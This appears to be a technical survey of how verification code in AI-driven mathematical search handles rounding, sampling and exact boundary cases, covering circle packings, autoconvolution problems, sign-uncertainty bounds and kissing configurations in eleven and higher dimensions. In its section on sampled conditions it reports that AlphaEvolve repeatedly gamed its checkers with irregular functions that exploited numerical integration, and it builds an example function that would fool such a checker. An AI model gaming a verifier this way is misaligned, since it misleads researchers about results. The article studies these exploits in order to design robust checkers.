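Even a checker with zero tolerance rounds when it uses floating-point arithmetic, so the result at a contact can depend on how the programmer arranged the inequality. For example, a circle with radius 0.1 and centre at x = 0.9 should just touch the right-hand wall of the unit square. There are three natural ways to test whether the circle fits.

| Test in the code | Computed comparison | Result |
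|---|---|---|
| x + r ≤ 1 | 1.0 ≤ 1 | passes |
| x ≤ 1 − r | 0.9 ≤ 0.9 | passes |
| r ≤ 1 − x | 0.1 ≤ 0.09999999999999998 | fails |

The three tests are mathematically equivalent. However, the computer stores both 0.1 and 0.9 as slightly larger numbers, so the stored circle sticks out of the square by about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷. The third test correctly rejects the stored circle, while the other two accept it despite their zero tolerance. Two checkers with zero tolerance can therefore disagree about the same packing.

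The rounding errors in these comparisons don't affect the ranking of records. They are around 10⁻¹⁶, so by the n·e bound they could add only a few times 10⁻¹⁵ to the sum of 26 radii, and the published scores are given to only eight or nine decimal places. A zero-tolerance score of 2.63598308 is therefore reliable in every digit shown, even if a few of the circles overlap by around 10⁻¹⁶.

Rounding causes more trouble by making a checker reject valid packings than by making it accept invalid ones. Storing the best-known packing in floating point creates tiny gaps at some of its 78 contacts and tiny overlaps at others, so even the ideal packing would almost certainly fail at some contact. Berthold and colleagues leave their margin of 10⁻¹⁵ so that their packing is exactly feasible and also passes a checker that rounds. For 26 circles, the margin reduces the sum of the radii by at most 2.6 ×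 10⁻¹⁴.

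## Case reports: conditions tested only at sample points

A checker can test all 429 conditions on a packing of 26 circles, but many problems in mathematical analysis have a condition for every real number x. A function may have to be non-negative everywhere, or its score may be its largest value over all x. Code can evaluate a function at only finitely many points, so the checker uses a sample, such as a thousand values of x.

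Sampling can underestimate a maximum or overestimate a minimum, but never the reverse. This error is sometimes harmless. Georgiev and colleagues searched for a counterexample to Smale's conjecture about polynomials, which would be a polynomial and a complex number z that make a certain ratio larger than the conjecture allows. They tried values of z on a grid. A ratio that is too large at one grid point disproves the conjecture, whatever the values between the points. The search found no counterexample, and sampling could have missed one but couldn't have produced a false one.

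Sampling is a problem when a good score requires a low maximum or a high minimum, because a function can rise or fall between the sample points without affecting its score. For example, cos(200πx) equals 1 at every multiple of 0.01 and −1 halfway between them, so a checker that tests positivity only at multiples of 0.01 accepts a function that is negative on half of each interval. Georgiev and colleagues observed a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes, and one cause they list is a checker that tests positivity at discrete points instead of everywhere.

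Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, part of the AlphaEvolve documentation, warns users that the system may find inputs with artificially high scores. It recommends fixing random seeds during the search and then testing the winners on held-out data. The held-out test is the important step when conditions are sampled, because a fixed seed produces the same sample points every time and a search can adapt to them. The cosine above, for example, fails when tested at 0.005.

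### Fooling a numerical integral

In Problem 6.6, the score of a function f is the smallest value of a(t) = ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx for t from 0 to 1, divided by (∫ f(x) dx)². This was the first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried in the project. They had not yet thought of evolving search programs, so they asked AlphaEvolve for f directly. To get more out of each slow call to the language model, their code also scored thousands of simple transformations of every suggestion. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and they report that it "always eventually figured out a way to cheat", with a highly irregular function that exploited the numerical integration and got an impossibly high score.

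They don't describe these functions, but one is easy to build for a simple checker. Suppose the checker estimates each integral by adding up the values at x = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on and multiplying by 0.01, and tries the shifts t = 0.005, 0.015, …, 0.995. Let f equal 1 at the hundred points 0, 0.01, …, 0.99, 1,000 at the points 0.005, 0.015, …, 1.985, and 0 everywhere else. The estimate of ∫ f(x) dx is 100 × 0.01 = 1, because none of the high values lies at a sample point. But every shift moves the hundred sample points onto high values, so the estimate of a(t) is 100 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 1,000. The computed score is therefore 1,000, although no function can truly score more than about 0.411. The true integral of this f is zero, since f is non-zero at only finitely many points.

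Georgiev and colleagues write that if they tried the problem again, they would evolve search programs and allow only bounded step functions with fixed step sizes. A step function is constant on each of a series of intervals, so a narrow spike could no longer go undetected between two sample points.

### Why step functions leave nothing between the points

Problem 6.2 in the same paper is about the self-convolution of a function,

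(f ∗ f)(t) = ∫ f(x) f(t − x) dx.

Here f is non-negative and equals zero outside the interval from −¼ to ¼, and the aim is to make the ratio

R = maxₜ (f ∗ f)(t) / (∫ f(x) dx)²

as small as possible. Sampling t would make R look smaller than it is.

Let f be a step function whose steps all have width w. Then f ∗ f is a sum of terms, one for each pair of steps. Each term is the product of the two heights times the length over which one interval overlaps a shifted, reflected copy of the other. This overlap grows linearly from 0 to w, then shrinks linearly to 0. Its slope changes only when the ends of the intervals line up, at grid points spaced w apart, so f ∗ f is linear between neighbouring grid points. A linear function on an interval is largest at one of the ends, so f ∗ f reaches its maximum at a grid point, and a checker that computes only the grid values finds that maximum exactly, apart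 from rounding.

With two steps, of height a from −¼ to 0 and height b from 0 to ¼, there are five grid points.

| t | −½ | −¼ | 0 | ¼ | ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (f ∗ f)(t) | 0 | a²/4 | ab/2 | b²/4 | 0 |

The integral of f is (a + b)/4. For a = b = 1, the maximum is ½, the squared integral is ¼, and R = 2. For a = 2 and b = 1, the grid values are 0, 1, 1, ¼ and 0, and R = 1 / (9/16) = 16/9 (about 1.778). This is the smallest R possible with two steps. When a ≥ b, R is the larger of 4a²/(a + b)² and 8ab/(a + b)². The two are equal at a = 2b. Increasing a/b from 2 raises the first, and decreasing it toward 1 raises the second.

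A checker can calculate the wrong ratio if it tests the wrong sample points. If it tried only t = ±⅛ and ±⅜, it would give the constant function a = b = 1 a ratio of 1.5 instead of 2. That false ratio would beat 1.5032, the best upper bound that Georgiev and colleagues report for the problem. According to Wang and colleagues, AlphaEvolve reached that bound with a function of 600 steps. The earlier record was 1.50992. Before that, some mathematicians had conjectured that the best value was π/2, about 1.571, which a function of ten steps is enough to disprove.

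*Improved bounds on the supremum of autoconvolutions* (2009) notes that the best constant in this problem stays the same if one considers only non-negative step functions. The remedy also suits Problem 6.6, because a(t) is linear between multiples of w there too. Its smallest value for t from 0 to 1 occurs at a multiple of w, provided 1 is itself a multiple of w.

An irregular function is not suspicious if its score is computed exactly. Problem 6.3 asks for a non-negative f that makes the integral of (f ∗ f)² as large as possible relative to the maximum of f ∗ f times its integral. For a step function, the integral of (f ∗ f)² over a piece of width w, where f ∗ f runs linearly from u to v, is exactly w(u² + uv + v²)/3. The two-step function with a = 2 and b = 1 scores 43/54, about 0.796. AlphaEvolve first reached 0.8962 with 50 steps, and later 0.961 with 50,000 steps. Georgiev and colleagues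 call that last function highly irregular and hard to plot. The same was true of the cheating functions in Problem 6.6, but here the formula accounts for any gain from a jagged shape.

A checker can accept arbitrary functions if it converts them to step functions before scoring them. Georgiev and colleagues did this for the Hausdorff–Young inequality, which compares the size of a function with the size of its Fourier transform. The step function is itself a legitimate candidate, so the ratio of these sizes for the step function is a valid bound even if it approximates the original function badly. In *math discovery at scale*, Tao reports that AlphaEvolve could choose the number and width of the steps, provided the score made a conservative allowance for the discretisation error.

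### Peaks between the points of a mesh

Polynomials on the unit circle have no such convenient grid. Take a polynomial p of degree n whose coefficients are all 1 or −1, and let z run over the complex numbers of absolute value 1. The average of |p(z)|² is always n + 1, so it is natural to divide |p(z)| by √(n + 1). Mathematicians want to know how flat the result can be, that is, how low its maximum M and how high its minimum m can get. Checking only a mesh of sample points can underestimate M and overestimate m, making the polynomial look flatter than it is.

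Georgiev and colleagues evaluated p at K equally spaced points on the circle. They call the mesh dense, but for degrees up to 100 they give "K=6,7" as a good balance of accuracy and speed, with no explanation. If this meant seven points, the checker would be useless. The polynomial

p(z) = (1 − z⁷)(1 + z + z² + … + z⁶)

has seven coefficients of 1 followed by seven of −1, and it equals zero at all seven points with z⁷ = 1. Its sampled maximum is 0, while its true M is about 2.72 and no polynomial can have M below 1. The printed numbers are more likely exponents or a misprint. In any case, they re-evaluated the finished polynomials on finer meshes.

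A bound on the derivative shows how fine the mesh must be. Write z = e^(iθ), so that p becomes a function of the angle θ. The derivative of each term aₖe^(ikθ) has absolute value k, so the derivative of p has absolute value at most 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2. Every angle is within π/K of a mesh point. The true maximum of |p| therefore exceeds the sampled one by at most π/K times n(n + 1)/2, and after division by √(n + 1),

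M ≤ sampled M + πn√(n + 1) / (2K).

This correction is larger than necessary, because a smooth function is nearly flat around its peak. If we multiply p by a complex number of absolute value 1 that makes its value at the peak real and positive, the real part of the product also peaks there. Its slope there is zero, so its second derivative limits how far it falls nearby. The second derivative is at most 1² + 2² + … + n² = n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/6 in absolute value, so the sampled maximum of |p| is too low by at most (π/K)²/2 times this sum. For degree 100 the two corrections to M are as follows.

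| Mesh points K | Correction from the first derivative | Correction from the second derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.58 | 0.166 |
| 10,000 | 0.158 | 0.0017 |
| 100,000 | 0.0158 | 0.000017 |

The better correction doesn't apply to the minimum of |p|. Where p has a zero on the circle, |p| can form a sharp V, like |x| at 0, so the error there can be proportional to the distance from the zero to the nearest mesh point.

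Odlyzko (2017), in *Search for ultraflat polynomials with plus and minus one coefficients*, combined a coarse mesh with derivative bounds to search every polynomial up to degree 52, which took about 30 years of single-core computing time. The search evaluated each candidate at typically 32 points on the upper half of the circle, which is enough because real coefficients make the lower half a mirror image. It discarded a candidate if any value was too large or too small. Every sampled value lies between the true minimum and maximum, so this step cannot discard a good polynomial. A slower program then used bounds on the first and second derivatives to find the true extremes of the remaining candidates.

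The precision matters because many polynomials are nearly tied. In a symmetric class that Odlyzko studied separately, the best M at degree 102 is 1.2633 and the next is 1.2647. The second-derivative bound would guarantee the right order with 12,000 mesh points, but not quite with 10,000. His data suggest that for high degrees the best M approaches 1.27 and the best m approaches 0.64.

These results also provide a test for AlphaEvolve's checker. Up to degree 52, a score better than the optimum found by exhaustive search would almost certainly be an error caused by checking only at mesh points. Georgiev and colleagues report scores roughly comparable with earlier results up to degree 40 and worse scores at higher degrees, so there is no sign that the search exploited the gaps between mesh points.

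A moving object raises the same difficulty, with time in place of the angle. The moving sofa problem asks for the largest flat shape that can slide round a right-angled corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve specified the sofa's position only at a list of times, so the shape could cut through a wall between two listed times. Tao explains in *math discovery at scale* that the scoring function therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stay inside the corridor at all times. One way to prove this is to bound the speed. If no point travels further than δ between two consecutive listed times, a point that is at least δ/2 from the walls at both times stays inside in between. With this conservative score, AlphaEvolve rediscovered Gerver's sofa, which is optimal, and found new designs for variants of the problem, including one in three dimensions.

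### Touching zero without crossing it

In the next problem, a sampling error or a rounding error can change the score completely instead of slightly. The Fourier transform of a function f is

f̂(ξ) = ∫ f(x) e^(−2πixξ) dx,

so f̂(0) is simply the integral of f. Take an even function f that is negative at 0 and has a negative integral, but is non-negative far from 0, and suppose that f̂ is also non-negative far from 0. Let A(f) be the distance from 0 beyond which f is never negative, in other words the position of its last sign change. An uncertainty principle states that A(f) and A(f̂) can't both be very small, because their product is at least some constant C. According to *New Sign Uncertainty Principles* (2020), Bourgain, Clozel and Kahane began to study this in 2010, with number theory in mind.

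Any suitable function gives an upper bound on C. Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve search among functions of the form

f(x) = p(2πx²) e^(−πx²),

where p is a polynomial chosen so that f equals its own Fourier transform. The exponential factor is always positive, so f has the same sign as p. If the last sign change of p is at u, then A(f)² = u/(2π), and C is at most this number. For a bound of 0.32831, which AlphaEvolve matched, u is about 2.06.

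Beyond the last sign change, the optimal functions touch zero repeatedly without crossing it. *Hermite polynomials, linear flows on the torus, and an uncertainty principle* (2016) calls such a point a double root and proves that optimal functions exist and have infinitely many double roots. A polynomial has only finitely many roots, so functions of the form above can approach the best value but not reach it. AlphaEvolve's function for 0.32831 has six prescribed double roots, at about 3.64, 5.68, 33.0, 41.0, 50.1 and 53.8 on the scale of u. At each one f equals zero, which is the boundary case of the condition that f is non-negative there.

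The polynomial (x − 1)² touches zero at x = 1. A rounding error that lowers it by 10⁻¹² makes it cross zero twice, at 0.999999 and 1.000001, and one that raises it by 10⁻¹² leaves it with no real root. Simply storing decimal coefficients can cause such errors. The polynomial x² − 0.2x + 0.01 is (x − 0.1)², but in double precision the stored coefficients describe a polynomial that crosses zero twice, about 10⁻⁹ on either side of 0.1. The stored version of x² − 0.6x + 0.09, which is (x − 0.3)², never reaches zero.

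If the double root at 53.8 turns into two crossings, the last sign change moves there from 2.06, and the bound on C rises from 0.328 to about 8.56. The opposite mistake, missing two real crossings within a tiny interval, is worse for the reliability of the result, because the function gets credit for a last sign change much closer to 0 than its true one. A finer mesh helps little, because the search can place the two crossings arbitrarily close together.

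One can count the crossings in exact arithmetic with Sturm's theorem. *On positive functions with positive Fourier transforms* applies the theorem to functions of a similar kind. The theorem uses a list that begins with a polynomial and its derivative. Each later entry is the remainder when the entry two places before it is divided by the entry just before it, with the sign reversed. The number of distinct real roots between two points is the number of sign changes in the list at the left point minus the number at the right point. For (x − 1)² + c, the list is (x − 1)² + c, 2(x − 1), −c.

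| c | Signs far to the left | Signs far to the right | Distinct real roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| negative | +, −, + | +, +, + | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| zero | +, − | +, + | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| positive | +, −, − | +, +, − | 1 − 1 = 0 |

The answer depends only on the sign of c, which exact fractions determine with certainty.

Georgiev and colleagues wrote two checkers for this problem, a fast one in floating point, which they call leaky, and a slower, more reliable one in rational arithmetic. They had AlphaEvolve choose where to place the double roots instead of choosing the coefficients, so that the function touches zero by construction and a numerical search does not have to produce this. They again needed extended precision and rational arithmetic for a related problem on sphere packing bounds, where one function must never be positive beyond some distance and its transform must never be negative.

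| Prescribed double roots | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on C | 0.32831 | 0.32800 | 0.327917 | 0.32786 | 0.32784 | 0.324228 | 0.321591 |

The tenth double root improves the bound by 0.00002 and the eleventh by 0.0036, 180 times as much. Georgiev and colleagues don't comment on the jump or specify which checker produced which value. A checker that accepts invalid constructions could produce such a jump, but so could a better arrangement of roots. The values are possible, because Georgiev and colleagues cite unpublished work by other mathematicians with a bound of 0.3102. The published double roots are finite decimals, so anyone can recompute the bounds in exact fractions.

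### Negative at zero, or zero at zero?

Georgiev and colleagues state the problem with the constraints f(0) < 0 and f̂(0) < 0. In their search, however, they imposed f(0) = 0, which also makes f̂(0) zero because f equals f̂. Every function that AlphaEvolve found therefore violates both strict constraints as written.

Earlier papers allow equality. *Generalized sign Fourier uncertainty* (2020) defines its class of functions by the condition that the integral of Pf is at most 0, where P is a fixed function. With P = 1, this is f̂(0) ≤ 0. *Sign uncertainty principles and low-degree polynomials* (2022) proves a theorem for the case f̂(0) = 0. If p has degree n, this condition makes a weighted sum of the values of p at m = ⌊n/2⌋ + 1 points equal to zero, with positive weights, so the values either include both signs or are all zero. If they are all zero, the points can't all be double roots, because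 p would then have at least 2m roots, more than its degree allows. So p changes sign at or beyond the first of the points. The only new trivial candidate that equality allows is the zero function, which a problem with non-strict constraints has to exclude.

It makes sense to search at equality because a function with f(0) < 0 can be changed to one with f(0) = 0 without worsening its score. If f = f̂ and f(0) is negative, adding a suitable multiple of e^(−πx²), which is also its own Fourier transform, raises f(0) to exactly 0. The added term is positive everywhere, so f stays non-negative wherever it already was, and the last sign change can't move outwards.

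Going back is harder. Subtracting a tiny multiple of e^(−πx²) makes f(0) negative, as the problem demands, but it also pushes f below zero at every double root, and the last sign change jumps to the outermost one. The function needs some room first. For a number s slightly larger than 1, define

h(x) = f(x/s) + s f(sx).

The Fourier transform swaps the two terms, so h is its own transform, and h(0) is still 0. Both terms are non-negative when |x| is at least s·A(f). For almost every s, they share no roots in that range, so h is strictly positive there. It also decays more slowly than e^(−πx²), so subtracting a small enough multiple of e^(−πx²) keeps h non-negative beyond s·A(f) and makes h(0) negative. The new function satisfies the strict constraints, its score is at most s² times the old one, and s can be as close to 1 as we like. The strict and non-strict versions therefore give the same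 upper bound on C, and any bound correctly proved using an f with f(0) = 0 also holds for the problem as stated.

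## Case report: kissing configurations in eleven dimensions

Slightly reducing every radius repairs overlaps in a circle packing, but not in a kissing configuration. The outer spheres must be as large as the central one, so shrinking them alone isn't allowed. Shrinking all the spheres together doesn't help either, because two outer spheres overlap when their directions from the central sphere's centre are less than 60° apart, and scaling doesn't change angles.

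A small overlap can mean that a valid arrangement is close by or that none exists. For 13 spheres of radius 1 in three dimensions, the smallest angle between any two is at most 57.14°, so some pair always overlaps by at least 0.087. In higher dimensions, this minimum overlap is usually unknown. *Structure of kissing arrangements in ℝ¹²* (2026) raised the record in twelve dimensions from 840 spheres to 841, and also reports 842 directions whose largest pairwise cosine is about 0.5009, above the limit of 0.5. The closest pairs are 59.94° apart, and their spheres overlap by about 0.0018. Attempts to remove the overlap by adjusting the arrangement have failed so far.

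The record in eleven dimensions stood at 582 spheres for roughly 40 years, according to *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026). Mikhail Ganzhinov raised it to 592 in a 2022 preprint, and Google DeepMind (2025) announced that AlphaEvolve had found a configuration of 593.

### The loss behind the 593 spheres

Georgiev and colleagues fixed the number of spheres in advance and had AlphaEvolve choose a direction for each. They placed a sphere of radius 1 in each direction, with its centre at distance 2 from the origin so that it touched the central sphere. Any two centres separated by a distance d less than 2 received a penalty of 2 − d. The loss was the sum of the penalties over all pairs (175,528 pairs for 593 spheres).

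A checker that only accepted or rejected arrangements would give every invalid one the same score, so the search could not favor those closer to being valid. The loss measures that closeness, but only roughly. A loss of 0.01 may come from a single overlapping pair, in which case deleting one of the two spheres leaves a valid arrangement. It may also come from ten thousand pairs that each overlap by a millionth, in which case deleting one sphere leaves most of the overlaps in place.

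In theory, a loss of zero means that the configuration is valid. Georgiev and colleagues point out that a program can reach zero numerically if, for example, every sphere has some slack. Often it can only reach a very small loss. They found that when the loss is below about 10⁻²⁰, simple mathematical results can turn the approximate solution into an exact one.

Double precision can't measure a loss that small. Just below 2, neighbouring double-precision numbers are 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so the computed penalty for a pair is either zero or at least 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. A pair that overlaps by 10⁻²⁰ will be computed as either touching or overlapping by more than ten thousand times the true amount.

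### Comparing distances with lengths

For the exact step, Georgiev and colleagues refer to the original report on AlphaEvolve, which uses the following lemma. Let m be the largest distance from the origin to any point in a finite set of non-zero points. If every two of the points are at least m apart, their directions form a kissing configuration.

To prove this, take two of the points, x and y, with lengths a and b, where a ≥ b. Their squared distance is a² + b² − 2x·y, where x·y is the dot product. By assumption this is at least m², and m² is at least a². Subtracting a² gives b² − 2x·y ≥ 0, so

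x·y ≤ b²/2 ≤ ab/2.

The cosine of the angle between x and y is x·y divided by ab, so it is at most ½ and the angle is at least 60°. The angle equals 60° only if both points have length m and are m apart.

If all coordinates are whole numbers, so are all squared lengths and squared distances. The checker then only has to compare the smallest squared distance with the largest squared length, which it can do without square roots, rounding or a tolerance.

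The test can reject valid directions when the points have very different lengths. For example, (1, 0) and (1, 3) are about 71.6° apart, but the test rejects them because their squared distance, 9, is less than the larger squared length, 10. Points of nearly equal length avoid this problem.

An arrangement with slack can always be converted to whole-number coordinates. Suppose the directions are points at distance 1 from the origin and every two of them are at least 1 + s apart, where the slack s is positive. If we multiply all coordinates by a large number M and round them to the nearest whole numbers, the rounding moves each point by at most √11/2, or about 1.66, in eleven dimensions. Each point is then at most M + 1.66 from the origin, and every two points are at least M(1 + s) − 3.32 apart, so the lemma applies once M·s is about 5. For a slack of 10⁻¹⁰, whole numbers with eleven digits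 are enough.

If some spheres must touch, no choice of M is guaranteed to work, because rounding may push a touching pair closer together. Whole-number coordinates can then work only if the arrangement fits an integer grid exactly.

### Six points on a triangular grid

Six equal circles around a central one, with neighbours exactly 60° apart, illustrate what makes a grid suitable. In ordinary coordinates, no six integer points lie in these directions from the centre, because the tangent of an angle between two integer vectors is rational whenever it is defined, and the tangent of 60° is √3, which is irrational.

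The difficulty disappears if we measure along two vectors e and f of length 1 that are 60° apart. The pair (a, b) now stands for the point ae + bf, and its squared length is

a² + ab + b²,

which is a whole number if a and b are. The six points are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, −1), and the formula gives each of them a squared length of 1.

| Pairs | Example | Difference | Squared distance |
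|---|---|---|---|
| 6 neighbouring | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, −1) | 1 |
| 6 next but one | (1, 0) and (−1, 1) | (2, −1) | 3 |
| 3 opposite | (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | (2, 0) | 4 |

The smallest squared distance and the largest squared length are both 1, so the six points pass the lemma's test with equality. They would fail if the programmer wrote "greater than" instead of "at least".

In ordinary coordinates, the first two points are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.8660254037844386). Double precision gives their squared distance as 0.9999999999999999, so the correct operator also rejects a valid arrangement.

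*GigaEvo* (2025), an open-source system that evolves programs, used AlphaEvolve's integer formulation to search for a configuration of more than 840 spheres in twelve dimensions. Its programs had to use algebraic ideas such as the symmetries of a lattice, because there are too many combinations of integer points to try one by one.

### EinsteinArena in April 2026

EinsteinArena, a website that opened on 19 March 2026, lets AI agents compete on open mathematical problems. These agents are programs in which a language model works through a task in many steps. They can download the checkers and the best submissions, and discuss the problems in public threads. The eleven-dimensional problem required 594 spheres and used the same kind of loss as AlphaEvolve.

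Several agents spent a long time making small improvements to an arrangement with a loss of about 0.156. Together AI's announcement of the site, *EinsteinArena* (2026), dates the breakthrough to 8 April, when an agent named alpha_omega_agents submitted a much better arrangement whose spheres still overlapped slightly. Bianchi and colleagues give its loss as 0.0119. The arrangement had 594 spheres, and the record of 604 came later.

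Other agents then reduced the overlaps while keeping the same pattern of 17,088 critical pairs. The losses soon became too small for the double-precision checker, and Together AI had to improve it overnight during the competition. The revised checker calculates with 80 digits. Bérczi's warning about changing the harness during an experiment applies only partly here, because the new checker measured the overlaps more precisely but kept the condition that centres must be at least 2 apart.

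An agent called KawaiiCorgi made the next advance by replacing the loss with one that is easier to minimise. If all vectors cᵢ have squared length 4, two spheres touch exactly when the dot product of their vectors is 2. The agent therefore minimised a sum of terms

(cᵢ·cⱼ − 2)².

Bianchi and colleagues write the sum over all pairs, but it makes sense only for pairs that are meant to touch, since the others should have dot products below 2.

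The agent approximated the equations by linear ones and solved these with LSQR, a standard method for large least-squares problems. Repeated linear approximation can be very fast, as a single equation shows. To solve x² = 4 from the guess 2.01, write x = 2.01 + u and ignore u², which is tiny. This leaves 4.0401 + 4.02u = 4, so x is about 2.000025. Repeating the step reduces the error from 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ to about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Near an exact solution, each round roughly squares the error, so a few rounds can add dozens of correct digits if the arithmetic is precise enough.

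The loss fell to about 10⁻⁵⁰. Bianchi and colleagues report a starting value of about 10⁻¹⁰, while Together AI's earlier account gives 10⁻¹³. The discrepancy hardly matters because both are far above the final value.

The number of contacts suggested that an exact solution existed. The 594 vectors have 6,534 coordinates, and if the 17,088 critical pairs all touch, the coordinates must satisfy one equation for each pair and one for the length of each vector. Arbitrary equations that outnumber the coordinates by this much would have no common solution.

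The agent then found that most dot products were very close to whole numbers such as −2, 0 and 1. It rounded the approximate values to exact ones, for example 1.9999… to 2. This step, called integer snapping, produced an arrangement of 594 spheres with a loss of exactly zero. According to Together AI, the final refinement came 48 hours after the first submission.

### What the near misses established

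The submission with a loss of 10⁻⁵⁰ proved that 594 directions can be pairwise separated by at least 60° minus about 10⁻⁵⁰ radians. It did not prove that 594 spheres fit, so AlphaEvolve's 593 remained the proven record until an agent submitted the exact version.

A sufficiently small loss would have proved that a valid arrangement of 594 spheres exists. By the extreme value theorem, some arrangement has the smallest loss. If no arrangement were valid, that minimum would be positive, and no submission could have a loss below it. But nobody had worked out how small the minimum could be in that case, so a loss of 10⁻⁵⁰ did not settle the question.

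The near misses were still useful because they showed which spheres touch and which whole numbers to try. Rounding to integers only produces a guess, since it can create an overlap or change a vector's length. The proof is a second test, run on the rounded vectors, and it doesn't depend on how they were found. Bianchi and colleagues use exact arithmetic for integer submissions.

To take first place on EinsteinArena, a submission must also beat the current best score by a minimum amount, which the organisers set separately for each problem. This threshold prevents rounding differences between computers from changing the lead. It needs particular care for kissing configurations, because a threshold of 10⁻⁹, for instance, would treat losses of 10⁻¹³ and zero as a tie, although only a loss of zero proves anything about the kissing number.

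A threshold doesn't guarantee that the leader holds the overall record, either. For 21 circles in a rectangle of perimeter 4, Bianchi and colleagues list a sum of 2.365832255 as a new best result. It beats AlphaEvolve's by 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ but is lower than the 2.36583237 that FICO reports.

### Checking 604 spheres by hand

Bianchi and colleagues then had agents extend the 594-sphere construction. The agents reached 600 spheres fairly easily using integer snapping. They then found that all the constructions from 594 to 600 shared 496 vectors, and looked for vectors with irrational coordinates to add to these. By 11 April they had reached 604 spheres.

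The result is regular enough to check without a computer. All 604 vectors have squared length 4, so the configuration is valid if no two of them have a dot product above 2. The construction divides the first eight coordinates into four pairs and uses three perpendicular vectors of length 1 in the last three coordinates:

u₁ = ⅓(2, 1, 2), u₂ = ⅓(2, −2, −1), u₃ = ⅓(1, 2, −2).

| Group | Vectors | Number |
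|---|---|---|
| A | ±2 in one of the first eight coordinates | 16 |
| B | ±1 in four coordinates, for 30 choices of the four | 480 |
| C | ±1 in both coordinates of a pair, plus ±√2 uⱼ | 96 |
| D | √2(±uᵢ ± uⱼ), with i and j different | 12 |

Six of the 30 choices in group B consist of two whole pairs. Each of the other 24 has three of the first eight coordinates, no two from the same pair, and one of the last three. Any two of the 30 choices share at most two coordinates, so vectors from different choices have a dot product of at most 2. Two vectors from the same choice differ in at least one sign, so their dot product is also at most 2.

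The remaining combinations are just as short to check.

| Groups | Largest dot product |
|---|---|
| A with A, A with D | 0 |
| A with B, A with C | 2 |
| B with C, if B uses two whole pairs | 2 |
| B with C, if B uses one of the last three coordinates | 1 + 2√2/3, about 1.943 |
| B with D | 4√2/3, about 1.886 |
| C with C, C with D, D with D | 2 |

The two irrational values are below 2 if 2√2 < 3. Squaring both sides gives 8 < 9, so the decimals aren't needed.

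Many pairs of vectors have a dot product of exactly 2, the maximum allowed, so a strict checker would reject the configuration. A non-strict checker in double precision could also reject it, because √2 × √2 evaluates to 2.0000000000000004. Even 80 digits would leave a rounding error in √2. An exact checker can avoid rounding by storing each number as a + b√2, with a and b rational, and applying the rule √2 × √2 = 2.

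### Later records

In the most recent account, *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) still give 604 as the record in eleven dimensions. They add that The Station, another system of cooperating agents, has since reported exact 604-point configurations and theorems about their structure. Georgiev and colleagues list an upper bound of 868, so 604 may be far from the best possible.

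Ma, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Kissing Numbers with Game-theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, avoided overlaps from the start by training a system to fill in a table of the cosines between spheres using only a short list of values, all at most ½. The system set records in dimensions 25 to 31. In thirteen dimensions it found 1,146 spheres whose cosines are all rational, which makes every angle easy to check exactly. The overall record there was 1,154, in an arrangement with some irrational cosines, so requiring rational cosines can exclude the best known configurations.

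In September 2026, Yang and colleagues raised the lower bound on the kissing number in nineteen of the dimensions between 25 and 55. A month later, Lin (2026) improved seven bounds in *New Lower Bounds for Kissing Numbers in Dimensions 32–35 and 37–39*. The table gives some of the changes.

| Dimension | Previous bound | New bound | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 197,579 | 197,580 | Yang and colleagues |
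| 43 | 2,545,056 | 2,553,792 | Yang and colleagues |
| 32 | 347,584 | 352,320 | Lin |
| 38 | 591,900 | 605,322 | Lin |

In dimension 25, no sphere had slack on its own, but Yang and colleagues made room for one more by moving a layer of 552 points together, keeping the angles within the layer fixed. They verified the remaining strict inequalities with interval arithmetic. For the other dimensions, they used integers, fractions and algebraic arguments.

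Lin checked every pair of vectors with a test that works for different lengths, unlike the lemma above. Two integer vectors pass if

x·y ≤ 0 or 4(x·y)² ≤ |x|²|y|².

Squaring removes the square roots from the lengths but loses the sign of the dot product, so the first condition has to accept pairs of vectors at 90° or more. The pair (1, 0) and (1, 3), which the lemma's test rejects, passes the squared test because 4 ≤ 10. The squared test rejects two identical vectors, so a configuration can't count the same sphere twice.

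The program tested between 62 billion and 296 billion pairs in each of the seven configurations, and all the checks took about five minutes on a laptop. In every configuration the largest cosine was exactly ½, so the program would have rejected all seven records if this line of code had said "less than" instead of "at most".

Lin kept this program separate from the search code. For *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026), an AI agent wrote and ran both the search and the exact verification program, and the human author then checked the verification code and the certificates. An agent that misreads a condition can make the same mistake in both programs, and exact arithmetic would not reveal it. A person can find the mistake by reading the verification code, which is usually much shorter than the search code.

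## How a boundary case can be proved valid

A proof that a construction is feasible has to deal with rounding errors. Interval arithmetic allows them but tracks how large they can be, while exact arithmetic avoids them. In general only exact arithmetic can confirm that two spheres touch, but it can be very slow. Some of the best proofs therefore use exact algebra for the contacts and intervals for everything else.

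### One distance in interval arithmetic

Two discs of diameter 1 don't overlap if their centres are at least 1 apart. Suppose the centres are (0, 0) and (2/3, 7/9), and the computer keeps only two decimals. It stores each number as a lower and an upper bound, rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up at every step.

| Quantity | True value | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.6667 | 0.66 to 0.67 |
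| 7/9 | 0.7778 | 0.77 to 0.78 |
| (2/3)² | 0.4444 | 0.43 to 0.45 |
| (7/9)² | 0.6049 | 0.59 to 0.61 |
| squared distance | 1.0494 | 1.02 to 1.06 |

The squared distance is certainly above 1, so the discs have a gap between them. Taking the square root would weaken the result, because √1.02 is about 1.00995, which rounds down to 1.00 and proves only that the distance is at least 1, not that it is more than 1.

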